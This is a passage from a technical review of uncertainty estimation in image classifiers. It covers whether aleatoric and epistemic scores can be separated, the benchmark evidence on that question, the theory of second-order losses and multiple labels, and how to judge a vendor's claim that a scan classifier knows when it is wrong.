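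De Jong and colleagues object to using the correlation as a test. If ambiguity and missing knowledge tend to occur in the same images, accurate scores for the two must also correlate, so they regard a high correlation on ImageNet as a sign of a good model. They are right that a correlation alone cannot prove that the split has failed. But their argument does not explain why the scores agree so much more closely with each other than we would expect from the human votes. Whatever the reason, a correlation of 0.99 makes the two scores nearly interchangeable in use.

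Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the parts behave alike because the formula computes both from the same logits. To see how this can happen, suppose that two networks choose between penguin and seal, and that their logits always differ by the same amount. The first column gives the penguin logit minus the seal logit for each network.

| Lead of penguin | Probability of penguin | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
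|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 0.993 and 0.953 | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.953 and 0.731 | 0.39 | 0.050 |
| 1 and −1 | 0.731 and 0.269 | 0.58 | 0.111 |

The mutual information grows about twelvefold from the first row to the last, although the networks' logits are equally far apart in all three rows. This is because softmax compresses differences between networks when one class is well ahead. Both parts are therefore low for easy images and high for images near the boundary between two classes.

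### Trying each part on the other's task

A second check is to test each score on the other's task. If the scores work as intended, mutual information should be better at detecting unfamiliar images, and mean entropy at matching human disagreement. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that mean entropy was almost always better at detecting corrupted images. Mutual information did notably well at matching human disagreement, although many researchers assume it is of little use on familiar images.

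The performance of mutual information varied between methods. For a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, it was clearly worse than mean entropy at detecting corruption. For MC Dropout, the two were about equal on lightly corrupted images, but mutual information fell behind as the corruption increased. In correctness prediction, mutual information was among the worst aggregators for the deep ensemble and as good as the others for HET-XL. The shallow ensemble, the best of the twelve methods at OOD detection, fell to the baseline's level when the researchers replaced its best aggregator with mutual information. They recommend choosing an aggregator by testing it on the task, not by what it is supposed to measure.

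Corrupted images are an imperfect test of whether two scores measure different things, because blur and noise remove information and could make an image harder for anyone to recognise. Part of any rise in the aleatoric score would then be correct. But Mucsányi and colleagues assume that people would still give the same labels at corruption severity two.

The 2025 study by Hofman and colleagues found mutual information to be the best score for OOD detection, but it compared mutual information only with other epistemic scores, so it does not necessarily contradict these results. Its general formula splits uncertainty into a different pair of scores for each loss. The logarithmic loss gives mean entropy and mutual information. The table gives the values of the three epistemic scores for two networks that give penguin probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The last two columns are AUROCs for an ensemble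 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on the new classes of CIFAR-100, and for a Laplace approximation on ImageNet tested on ImageNet-O, a set of images from other classes.

| Loss | What the epistemic score measures | Example | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Mutual information | 0.063 | 0.860 | 0.789 |
| Brier | Squared distance from the average prediction | 0.045 | 0.852 | 0.713 |
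| Zero-one | Disagreement about the most likely class | 0 | 0.762 | 0.678 |

The zero-one score is zero in the example because both networks rank penguin first, and the score doesn't depend on how confident they are. Mutual information came first in all 23 of the study's comparisons of this kind. This is compatible with the result of the 2024 test, because none of the comparisons included an aleatoric score such as mean entropy, which might have done better still. The unfamiliar images also came from other datasets, while the 2024 test used damaged versions of familiar ones.

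Hofman and colleagues also found that the best epistemic score depends on its use. In active learning, a network starts with a few labelled images, and its developers repeatedly label those with the highest epistemic scores. Of the three scores, the zero-one score needed the fewest labels to reach a given accuracy. Their explanation is that it selects only images on which the plausible predictions disagree about the label, while the other two also select images on which the predictions agree about the label but differ in confidence.

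The same study tested total uncertainty and its two parts in abstained prediction. It used random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, on two tabular datasets. The figures are average error rates as the share of rejected cases varies, using the scores that match the zero-one loss.

| Data | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of forest cover | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |
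| Poker hands | 0.156 | 0.236 | 0.193 |

Total uncertainty is the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, so if both parts ranked the poker hands in the same order, the total would rank them in that order too and have the same error rate. The total did clearly better, which shows that splitting uncertainty does not always produce two near-copies. But the split did not fully separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The five cards determine the type of a poker hand, so a model that makes errors has not learned the rules well enough. Adding the aleatoric part to the epistemic part still lowered the error rate from 0.193 to 0.156, which means that the supposedly aleatoric part contained information about epistemic uncertainty.

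### Pairing two separate scores

Since the formulas did not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Mucsányi and colleagues suggest taking each score from a different method. When they paired the feature distance from the Mahalanobis method with the baseline's softmax score, the rank correlation on ImageNet was only 0.15. They take this as evidence that the much higher correlations between the parts come from the formulas and not from the dataset.

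A user could then set a separate cut-off for each score. A scan with high softmax entropy and an ordinary distance is probably ambiguous, and repeating the scan may help. A scan with low entropy and a large distance may come from an unfamiliar machine, so the confident prediction needs checking.

This remedy has several costs:

- Mahalanobis needs unfamiliar images for its training, and its lead did not carry over to stronger damage.
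- Computing its distances takes more work per image than reading off a softmax output.
- The baseline's score is no better at matching human disagreement than it was on its own.

A bad score can also produce a low correlation, since random numbers have a correlation of about zero with anything. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore define disentanglement by four conditions, since each of the two scores must correlate strongly with its own kind of true uncertainty and weakly with the other kind. If ambiguity and missing knowledge occur together on ImageNet, as de Jong and colleagues argue, two accurate scores should be somewhat correlated. A value as low as 0.15 may mean that the Mahalanobis score misses some epistemic uncertainty, such as uncertainty about ordinary-looking images of classes that the network has learned badly. Its failure at predicting correctness is consistent with this.

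DDU also provides separate scores, using distance in feature space for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty. The distance score did badly on the corrupted ImageNet images. Adding the two scores to predict errors does not work well either, because the distance is usually so much larger that it dominates the sum.

### Changing one kind of uncertainty at a time

De Jong and colleagues use two experiments to test what happens to the scores when only one kind of uncertainty changes, which correlations between images cannot show. In one, they train a network on between 1 and 100 per cent of the data. More data should lower the epistemic score but not change the aleatoric score, because the test images are just as ambiguous as before. In the other, they randomly shuffle between 0 and 100 per cent of the training labels, which should raise the aleatoric score and leave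 the epistemic score largely unchanged. They use the change in accuracy to judge how much the true uncertainty has changed.

A score is consistent if it tracks the kind of uncertainty it is meant to measure, and orthogonal if it does not track the other kind. The uncertainty disentanglement error combines the results for both scores into one number. The researchers ran the experiments on the image collections CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a table of wine measurements and recordings of brain signals. They used four methods to produce several predictions, including MC Dropout and ensembles of ten networks, and repeated each experiment five times.

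They also compared two ways of splitting the uncertainty, the entropy formula and Gaussian logits. With Gaussian logits, each network outputs a mean and a variance for every logit. The average of the variances gives the aleatoric score, and the variation of the means between networks gives the epistemic score. Each then goes through softmax to produce an entropy.

The entropy formula did better. With deep ensembles, its epistemic score had a correlation above 0.95 with the changes in dataset size and stayed fairly steady as the labels became noisier. With Gaussian logits, label noise raised both scores, and the epistemic score had a correlation above 0.725 with the added noise. But the entropy formula's aleatoric score also changed when only the amount of data changed. De Jong and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.6 for this effect and conclude that no combination of methods was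 fully orthogonal.

The direction of the leakage is less clear. On CIFAR-10, de Jong and colleagues report that the aleatoric score usually rose with more data. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, it fell for most methods. For their deep ensemble, these were the average scores:

| Share of CIFAR-10 used for training | Aleatoric score | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.235 | 0.161 |
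| 100% | 0.084 | 0.037 |

Different training schedules may explain the disagreement. De Jong and colleagues trained for proportionally more passes on smaller datasets, so that networks with little data would not be undertrained. Many passes through a few images can also make a network overconfident, which would lower its entropy. In both studies, though, the aleatoric score depended on how much the network had learned.

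*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mori, 2022) had already found such interactions. It concluded that ensembles separated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty best. Flipout, which adds random variation to a network's weights, put almost all its uncertainty into the aleatoric part. In the later study, however, Flipout with the entropy formula was one of the two most reliable combinations, so a poor split in one test may be due to the formula and not to the method that produces the predictions.

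Shuffled labels are a rather artificial kind of ambiguity, because every image is equally likely to get a wrong label. A network could pass the test by becoming less confident about every image, without recognising which ones are hard to label. The experiments also measure how average scores change between training runs, while a user needs to compare images within one run. A method can therefore pass these tests even if its two scores rank the images in almost the same order.

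De Jong and colleagues trained a deep ensemble from scratch on ImageNet. Its epistemic score was both consistent and orthogonal, but its aleatoric score was not orthogonal. The epistemic result is better than expected from the 2024 benchmark. Part of the reason may be that Mucsányi and colleagues started every ImageNet network from the same pretrained one, which could make the members of an ensemble more alike. De Jong and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks and networks trained from scratch behave differently in their tests. But fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks were trained from scratch and most of their correlations were even higher.

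### Outlining tumours and other medical structures

The most favourable results come from segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to outline a tumour. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, combined four ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, one of which was to leave it out. Nineteen of the twenty combinations were possible. They trained each one from scratch five times on three sets of medical images:

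| Images | Number | Experts per image | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules in CT scans | 15,096 | 4 | Added blur, noise or changed contrast |
| Throat tumours in MRI scans | 2,260 | 4 | Simulated scanner faults and differences |
| Parts of the retina in photographs | 1,345 | 5 | Photographs from two other makes of camera |

The experts' disagreement at each pixel served as the reference for ambiguity. For OOD detection, the researchers had to turn each map of pixel scores into one number. A simple average would be misleading, because larger nodules tend to have more uncertain pixels and the detector could flag every large nodule as unfamiliar. They divided by the length of the outline to correct for this.

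To compare the scores, they defined a measure that is positive when the score that theory recommends for a task does better than the other one:

Δ = (arctan(U_c / U_i) − π/4) / (π/4)

Here U_c is the result with the recommended score and U_i is the result with the other one. The sign changes for measures where lower values are better. If mutual information had an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting unfamiliar images and mean entropy had 0.70, Δ would be 0.08. With the results reversed, it would be −0.08. Δ ranges from −1 to 1, but it can't exceed 0.41 when both detectors do at least as well as guessing, so values from different tasks are hard to compare.

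The recommended score did better for most combinations and tasks, unlike in the 2024 ImageNet benchmark. Ensembles of five networks had the best performance and Δ overall. Ordinary softmax networks usually did better than models designed to generate several plausible outlines, except in calibration, where the result depended on the dataset. An ensemble of softmax networks, the simplest of these combinations, performed very well on every task.

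The two kinds of uncertainty were still not independent. If they were, OOD detection should depend mainly on how a model handles epistemic uncertainty. But apart from the ensembles, the OOD detection results grouped by how the models handled aleatoric uncertainty, especially on the lung scans. Christensen and colleagues also warn that Δ does not directly measure dependence between the scores. Δ could be positive even if two scores ranked the images almost identically, as long as the recommended one was slightly better.

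They identify one cause of the remaining overlap as "epistemic collapse", in which the different versions of a network make almost the same prediction. The mutual information then becomes very small, so the total is almost equal to the aleatoric part. Earlier work found that the collapse gets worse as networks grow. In an extreme case from Mucsányi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, mean entropy averaged 0.076 for the shallow ensemble trained on all the data, while mutual information was zero to three decimal places.

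## Why the specialised tasks are harder

A score that mixes ambiguity with missing knowledge can still detect errors well, because the chance of an error depends only on their sum. This is one possible explanation for why the specialised tasks are harder. Other possible explanations are limits on what a network can learn from ordinary labels, disagreement about what the specialised tests should measure, and flaws in the tests themselves.

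### Errors depend only on a sum

Let p(k) be the true probability of class k for an image, meaning how often an informed person would choose that label. If the classifier predicts class k, its chance of being wrong is

1 − p(k) = (1 − max p) + (max p − p(k))

The term 1 − max p is the chance that even a perfect classifier errs, because the image is ambiguous. The term max p − p(k) is the classifier's shortfall, the extra chance of error from predicting class k, which is zero if k is the most likely class. Suppose 70 per cent of people would call an animal a penguin and 30 per cent a seal. A classifier that predicts seal then has a 0.70 chance of error, of which 0.30 comes from ambiguity and 0.40 from its shortfall. Hofman and colleagues (2025) derive a split of this form from a loss that counts errors. Because nobody knows the true probabilities, they average both terms over a network's second-order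 distribution.

Suppose a classifier is given 100 photographs. Sixty are easy, and it gets them all right. Twenty are blurred, and 60 per cent of people would call each one a penguin and 40 per cent a seal. The other twenty are sharp but show young animals that the classifier has learned badly. Twelve are clearly penguins and eight are clearly seals. For all forty difficult photographs, the classifier gives penguin a probability of 0.6 and predicts penguin.

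| Photographs | Expected error rate | From ambiguity | From shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Badly learned | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

An uncertainty score could rank either group higher or give both the same value. If it puts the easy photographs below both groups, its AUROCs are:

| Order of the two groups | Detecting errors | Detecting blurred photographs | Detecting badly learned photographs |
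|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred higher | 0.86 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Level | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Badly learned higher | 0.86 | 0.75 | 1 |

The order in which a score ranks the groups makes no difference to error detection, but the specialised tasks need opposite orders. A softmax score ranks the groups equally because the network gives them the same probabilities. For error detection, 0.86 is the best possible result unless the score contains information about which of the badly learned animals are seals.

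In the example, the level score does slightly better on the specialised tasks than on errors, although a better score could do the specialised tasks perfectly. Good error detection therefore does not imply that a score can separate the two groups, but the split does not determine how low the specialised results will be, which depends on the mix of images. Without the easy photographs, the level score would have an AUROC of 0.5 on every task.

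Results from real networks suggest that ambiguity and shortfall often occur together. Mucsányi and colleagues tested the Bregman decomposition, whose bias term measures how far a method's typical prediction is from the distribution of human votes. The bias had a rank correlation with ambiguity of between 0.45 and 0.52 on ImageNet and above 0.59 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, most methods' uncertainty scores had a correlation of at least 0.8 with the bias, much higher than with ambiguity.

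However, part of that 0.8 follows from how bias is defined. When the votes are unanimous and the baseline agrees with them, the baseline's bias is minus the logarithm of its top probability, which ranks those images in the same order as its uncertainty score.

The need for opposite orders cannot be the whole explanation either, because the benchmark let methods with a second-order distribution use a different aggregator, and so a different score, for each task. If these methods still did badly, their outputs probably lacked the information that the specialised tasks need.

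### What ordinary labels teach

Training with cross-entropy loss pushes a network towards the correct class probabilities. Suppose the true probability of penguin is 0.6 and the only other class is seal. The expected loss is 0.67 if the network predicts 0.6 for penguin, 0.69 if it predicts 0.5 and 0.98 if it predicts 0.9. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that the true probabilities always minimise its expected value.

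A user also needs only correct probabilities to decide when to abstain. Suppose that a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking a specialist has a loss of d. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − max p, so the user should ask the specialist whenever this is greater than d, which is Chow's rule. If d is 0.2, that means asking whenever the top probability is below 0.8. Changing d moves the cut-off but doesn't reorder the images, so the top probability is the best rejection score if the probabilities are correct. The rule treats the blurred and the badly learned photographs alike because an answer is equally risky for both.

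Extra outputs for predicting correctness or loss did not clearly improve error detection on ImageNet, possibly because they were trained on the same kind of label already used to train the softmax output.

A single label gives much weaker information about ambiguity. Even when a training photograph is badly blurred, the penalty is lowest if the network gives the photograph's one label a probability of 1. The network can learn that such photographs are ambiguous only if it treats similar ones alike and some are labelled penguin and others seal. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) compares this with tossing coins. Many tosses of one coin reveal its bias, but an image with one label is like a coin tossed once, so the network has to assume that similar images have similar label probabilities.

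Ordinary training can still teach a network something about ambiguity. If the network learned the correct probabilities for every image, its softmax entropy would measure ambiguity perfectly. Correlations of about 0.4 with human disagreement are well above zero, which is consistent with networks learning something about ambiguity.

The training loss contains no term for unfamiliar images, so two networks can have the same loss on the training data and respond quite differently to an unfamiliar image. The learnability theorems described earlier show that more data of the familiar kind cannot always solve this problem alone.

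Researchers have improved some results by supplying the missing information, such as corrupted images for the Mahalanobis method, held-out images for calibration and human votes for training.

These improvements do not show that missing signals cause most of the gap. Mahalanobis no longer performed best when the corruption became stronger. The votes brought the predicted probabilities closer to human answers, but may not have improved the ranking of ambiguous images.

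### Losses that reward false certainty

Evidential networks such as EDL and PostNet are designed to learn epistemic uncertainty from ordinary labels by outputting a second-order distribution. Bengs and colleagues examine whether minimising a loss can make such a distribution represent that uncertainty.

A simple approach is to average the ordinary loss for each possible list of class probabilities over the second-order distribution. Suppose again that the true probability of penguin is 0.6. A second-order distribution concentrated on 0.6 has an expected cross-entropy of 0.67. One split equally between 0.3 and 0.9 has the same average prediction but an expected loss of 0.92. The loss is therefore lower when the distribution shows no uncertainty about the probability, whether or not the network has enough data to justify that certainty.

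Bengs and colleagues prove this for repeated tosses of a coin. They require an appropriate loss to meet two conditions:

- The learner's expected uncertainty never rises as the number of tosses grows, and falls at some point.
- With unlimited tosses, the second-order distribution concentrates on the coin's true probability.

The averaged loss fails because its minimiser has no uncertainty at any sample size. It puts all its weight on 0.6 after six heads in ten tosses, just as it would after 60,000 heads in 100,000.

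EDL and PostNet add a penalty for departing from a very uncertain distribution. A constant λ sets its strength. The researchers prove that the loss still violates one of the conditions if λ is too small or too large. They also simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of the second-order distribution that minimised the loss. In this simulation, 0 means complete certainty and 9.97 means that every probability of heads is equally plausible:

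| Strength of penalty, λ | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.38 | 4.87 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 6.43 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 9.96 | 8.19 | 4.87 |

After ten tosses, the measured uncertainty can range from none to almost complete ignorance, depending on the penalty λ that the researcher chooses. With the three larger penalties, uncertainty falls as the data grow, which looks reasonable. A coin that landed heads only 5 per cent of the time gave broadly similar values. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems may leave a range of acceptable values for λ between the extremes, but the theorems provide no way to find one.

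In the benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues used a maximum penalty strength of 1 for EDL on CIFAR-10 but only 0.001 on ImageNet, where the stronger penalty prevented the network from learning. EDL's second-order distributions on the two datasets therefore partly reflect the different penalty strengths.

In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers look beyond the losses then in use and conclude that no meaningful second-order scoring rule seems to give a learner a reason to report its epistemic beliefs faithfully. These results apply to networks that learn a second-order distribution directly from labels. They do not rule out useful scores from ensembles, which get their variety from separate training runs.

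### What a second label adds

More labels per image would provide information that no change of loss can extract from single labels. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains this with X-rays of injured bones. A model gives each scan in a set a 50 per cent chance of needing a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half the patients clearly need a cast and the rest clearly do not. If each scan has one label and the model cannot tell the scans apart, it is trained on the same even mix of yes and no labels in both cases.

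A second independent opinion on each scan reveals the difference, because the two doctors disagree on about half the scans if all are ambiguous and on none if all are clear.

The same method separates the two groups of animal photographs. Two people would disagree about a blurred photograph with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, and would always agree about a sharp one. This rate measures aleatoric uncertainty, because it equals 1 − Σ p(k)², the chance that two labels drawn from the same distribution differ. The network predicts 0.6 and 0.4 for both groups, so the formula gives each a total uncertainty of 0.48. That total is all aleatoric for the blurred photographs and all epistemic for the sharp ones, which the network has learned badly.

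Ahdritz and colleagues develop this idea into higher-order calibration. A model meets this standard if, among all the images that receive the same second-order distribution, the true class probabilities follow that distribution. For the badly learned photographs, the model would have to predict a 60 per cent chance that the image is unambiguously a penguin and a 40 per cent chance that it is unambiguously a seal. They prove, without assumptions about how the data arise, that the aleatoric score of such a model equals the average true ambiguity of the images that receive the same prediction.

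In practice, the model learns from k independent labels per image. Its calibration error relative to the full standard shrinks as 1/√k, but two labels are enough for some uncertainty measures, including the disagreement rate above. Ahdritz and colleagues also report meaningful splits in image classification experiments.

The guarantee covers only an average, so if a model gave blurred photographs and badly learned ones the same second-order distribution, its aleatoric score could be right for the whole set and wrong for every image in it. The guarantee also applies only to images from the same source as those used for calibration. For one of the proposed procedures, the amount of data needed grows with the number of classes raised to the power of the number of labels per image. With two labels per image, going from ten classes to 1,000 multiplies this factor by 10,000. Collecting more than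 one label is also impossible for some questions, such as whether a particular patient recovered.

The proof and the example show that single labels can hide the source of uncertainty when a model cannot tell the images apart, but not how often this happens on ImageNet. A network may be able to recognise blur and learn, from other blurred images, that people disagree about such images.

### Where an ensemble's disagreement comes from

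Deep ensembles avoid second-order losses, but their disagreement does not necessarily reflect missing knowledge. Young (2026) argues in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this disagreement depends on how the networks train. If training leads every network to the same best prediction, the disagreement disappears even when that prediction is uncertain because of missing knowledge. In a small simulation, the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368, while the disagreement among eight networks fell from 0.231 near the start of training to 0.00035 after 3,000 times as much training.

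Training can also leave disagreement that comes only from the starting weights. Young proves this for a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training changes the weights only in directions that the examples cover, so the random starting values remain in all the others. The ensemble's variance for an input x is

α² ‖Px‖²

Here α is the typical size of the starting weights, and Px is the part of the input outside the directions covered by the training data. Doubling α makes the variance four times as large, even though the networks have learned from the same examples.

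Disagreement may still rank inputs usefully for OOD detection, even though the size of the score is arbitrary. Changing α² does not change the order of the inputs or the AUROC, because the factor is the same for every input. In this model, disagreement correctly increases as more of the input lies outside the familiar directions.

The loss of disagreement is a more plausible cause of poor rankings. It resembles both the "epistemic collapse" that Christensen and colleagues describe in medical segmentation and the shallow ensemble's near-zero mutual information on CIFAR-10. But Young's theorem assumes that every network approaches the same ideal prediction on all inputs, which may not hold for deep ensembles trained once on a fixed set of images. The experiments also use small synthetic problems.

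### Disputed definitions

A score can also do badly because it measures something different from the test. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use each of the two terms for several distinct quantities. "Aleatoric uncertainty" can mean any of these:

- the entropy of the process that produced the training labels
- the entropy of the data used for evaluation
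- the entropy that would remain in a model's prediction after unlimited training data
- the average entropy of the predictions that a model currently considers plausible

A specialised task may test a different quantity from the one the classifier learns. With unlimited data, an ImageNet classifier's predictions might match the original labelling process, but the ambiguity test uses votes that other people gave later under different instructions. "Epistemic uncertainty" can also mean different things, including uncertainty about a model's weights, the mutual information between the label and the weights, or the amount by which unlimited data would reduce the entropy of a prediction.

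Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision a user has to make and the loss that follows from it. They define uncertainty as the loss the user expects from the best available decision. The reducible part is how much this loss is expected to fall after the model receives more data, so it depends on which data the user collects.

Mean entropy and mutual information only estimate what would happen with unlimited data, and the estimates can be poor. The researchers show large errors even for very simple models whose Bayesian updates can be computed exactly. Some earlier experiments suggest that, with little data, treating all the uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate than using mutual information.

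They interpret the strong correlations between aleatoric and epistemic scores in the 2024 benchmark in the same way. An aleatoric score computed from limited data is uncertain, so it contains an epistemic part. This fits the finding that the average aleatoric score of a deep ensemble fell when its CIFAR-10 training set grew. But most of the correlations were higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, even though CIFAR-10 has several times as many training images per class. The amount of data therefore cannot be the only cause, though the images and networks also differ.

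Young challenges the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data can remove. To illustrate his argument, suppose a new medical scanner produces a bright spot that is equally likely to mean disease or nothing. A million more scans from the old machine would not show which it means, because they never contain the spot, but one scan from the new machine with a reliable diagnosis would.

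Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, stays at 0.69 no matter how many old scans the model receives, so all the uncertainty is epistemic by this measure. But it is not epistemic by the usual definition, because more data from the same source cannot reduce it. Young proves that the measure and the definition cannot both be right in this case. He proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data of the same kind can reduce and a part that only data from a different source can reduce.

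Young acknowledges that most researchers would probably say epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty that some data could reduce in principle. This definition avoids the contradiction, but they then have to specify which data. The proof therefore corrects a definition and does not show that epistemic uncertainty is irreducible.

The distinction may explain some of the conflicting results. De Jong and colleagues varied the amount of training data from one source, while OOD tests use images from a different source. In their study, the deep ensemble's epistemic score did well on ImageNet when the amount of data changed, but the deep ensemble in *probly* was only slightly better than the baseline at detecting similar new classes. The two studies also differ in other ways, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

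### How much of the gap is measurement

The raw results exaggerate the difference between the tasks, because an AUAC of 0.91 and a correlation of 0.46 are on different scales. A rough comparison is possible by asking how far each ImageNet result is from guessing to the best possible score, using the limits calculated earlier:

| Task | Result | Guessing | Upper limit | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
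| Abstained prediction, AUAC | 0.91 | 0.785 | 0.975 | 66% |
| Detecting similar new classes, AUROC | 0.777 to 0.806 | 0.5 | 1 | 55–61% |
| Matching human disagreement, rank correlation | 0.37 to 0.46 | 0 | 0.81 | 46–57% |

The new-class results are for the baseline and the best method in *probly*, while the others come from the 2024 benchmark. The order of the tasks stays the same, but the differences between them are much smaller than they first appear. These differences are also uncertain, because the measures weigh mistakes differently and because ambiguous images and small numbers of votes lower some of the highest achievable scores.

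The choice of training settings also favoured the predictive task. The test with mildly corrupted images penalised low scores even when the classifier's label was right.

Mucsányi and colleagues provide further evidence that the scores are more closely related to errors than to corruption. On ImageNet, almost all methods remained about as good at ranking wrong predictions above right ones as corruption increased, even when accuracy fell below 25 per cent. Even among badly corrupted images, the scores could still identify those the classifier was likely to get right. This pattern did not hold on CIFAR-10, where error detection became worse as accuracy fell.

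Hofman and colleagues likewise warn that an OOD result depends on both the uncertainty measure and the kind of unfamiliar image. But mild corruption cannot explain the results on new classes, because any label the classifier gives those images is wrong. A change of scale also cannot explain why the sub-ensemble did slightly better than the baseline at abstained prediction on CIFAR-10 but no better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images.

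### Separating the explanations

Measurement clearly accounts for some of the apparent gap, and error detection provably requires less information than the specialised tasks. Missing training signals plausibly cause most of the remaining difference. Testing this would require changing the labels and training images while keeping the network and the tests the same.

Researchers could collect about fifty votes for each image in a large set and leave several classes out of training. They would then train the same type of network in four ways:

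- with one label per image
- with five labels per image on a fifth as many images
- with one label per image on that smaller set, to measure the effect of having fewer images
- with one label per image and some examples of unfamiliar images

The specialised tests would match groups of images by error rate, as with the blurred and badly learned photographs, so that a good error detector would have no advantage. Every test would use AUROC as its metric, with training settings chosen for that test. The unfamiliar test images would have to differ in kind from those in training.

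If measurement caused most of the gap, the network with one label per image would do about equally well on all the tasks under these conditions. If missing signals were the main cause, it would still do badly on the specialised tests. A network should then rank ambiguous images better with five labels per image than with one on the same smaller set, and examples of unfamiliar images should help it detect new kinds.

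The researchers could test whether OOD detection is the wrong target by retraining the network twice, once with more images from the original source and once with images from the new one. They would then measure how much each change improved the prediction for every test image. If an epistemic score predicted these improvements well but was poor at identifying which images came from the new source, the problem would be the OOD test rather than the score.

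## Judging a claim that a model knows when it is wrong

Suppose a developer offers a hospital a classifier for scans and claims that it knows when it is wrong, citing an AUROC of 0.87 for correctness prediction on a held-out test set. This shows only that, on scans like those in the test set, a randomly chosen wrong prediction has an 87 per cent chance of getting a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. The hospital can therefore expect errors to be more common among high-scoring scans than among low-scoring ones.

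The result does not show that the score will rise on a scan from a new machine, or on a disease outside the classifier's list. It also does not show whether a high score comes from a poor scan or from poor learning. The hospital must choose a cut-off in advance, and a good ranking does not guarantee that the error rate below it will stay the same.

### What guessing would score

An error-detection score means little unless we know what a random ranking would score. Yoon and Kim, for example, measure error detection by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) instead of the AUROC, and count correct predictions as the positives. Their AUPR is roughly the share of accepted predictions that are correct, averaged as the cut-off loosens until every correct prediction is accepted, so a random ranking gets an AUPR about equal to the classifier's accuracy.

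On CIFAR-10, all eight methods in the comparison had an AUPR between 98.7 and 99.2 out of 100. Their accuracies were between 88 and 92 per cent, so guessing at random which predictions were correct would have scored about 90. Each method covered between 88 and 90 per cent of the distance from its own chance level to 100, so the small differences in AUPR mostly reflect differences in accuracy.

The same eight methods differed much more at recognising pictures of house numbers as unfamiliar, with AUPRs from 78 to 92. The chance level for this task is the share of familiar images among all the test images, so it changes with the relative sizes of the two test sets. A buyer who sees "99" for errors and "85" for unfamiliar images can't tell from these numbers alone how much harder the second task is.

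### Ranking errors on damaged images

Corrupting the test images is one way to check whether the ranking holds when conditions change. Mucsányi and colleagues found that on ImageNet the AUROC for correctness stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis, even as accuracy fell below 25 per cent at corruption severity five. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC fell along with accuracy.

The AUAC fell on ImageNet, as it must when accuracy drops so far, but its lead over plain accuracy grew. Part of that growth comes from the lower accuracy itself. The formula given earlier for a perfect ranking puts the largest possible lead at 0.19 when accuracy is 0.785 and 0.35 when it is 0.25. The researchers also rescaled the results so that a random ranking and a perfect ranking marked the ends of the scale, and the scores remained good.

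They suggest that the scores remain reliable on damaged images because ImageNet covers such a wide range of natural images. This is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in image size, network type and training, so they do not isolate the effect of the dataset. A hospital with a few thousand scans has no particular reason to expect the ImageNet result rather than the CIFAR-10 one.

A newer study, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026), partly agrees. The top softmax probability of ViT-B/16, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had an AUROC for correctness of 0.878 on ordinary ImageNet photographs and an average of 0.854 over 77 other test sets. However, 75 of those sets consist of artificially damaged photographs, so the other two have little effect on the average. These are ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs that classifiers often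 misclassify, and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions.

The AUROC also does not show which errors the score detects. Heavy damage creates many new errors, and the easily detected ones can keep the AUROC high while the score still misses the same confident errors as before.

### Why a fixed cut-off can fail

A hospital that accepts every prediction with an uncertainty score below a fixed cut-off needs to know the error rate among the accepted predictions. This rate can change a lot while the AUROC stays the same, because neither a larger proportion of wrong predictions nor damage that shifts all the scores together affects the AUROC.

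The table shows how large the effect can be if the scores of right and wrong predictions follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.87 in every row. The hospital has chosen a cut-off that accepts 90 per cent of the right predictions on ordinary images.

| Images | Accuracy | Share of predictions accepted | Error rate among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.785 | 79% | 10% |
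| Damaged, scores distributed as before | 0.25 | 51% | 56% |
| Damaged, all scores one standard deviation higher | 0.25 | 22% | 32% |
| Damaged, all scores one standard deviation lower | 0.25 | 81% | 70% |

In the second row, right and wrong predictions have the same score distributions as before, but the error rate among accepted predictions rises from 10 to 56 per cent because three quarters of all predictions are now wrong. To restore an error rate of 10 per cent, the hospital would have to tighten the cut-off until the system accepted only about 6 per cent of predictions. If the scores rise with the damage, the system rejects most images, but a third of the predictions it accepts are wrong. If the scores fall, the system accepts slightly more predictions than it did on ordinary images, and most of those it accepts are wrong.

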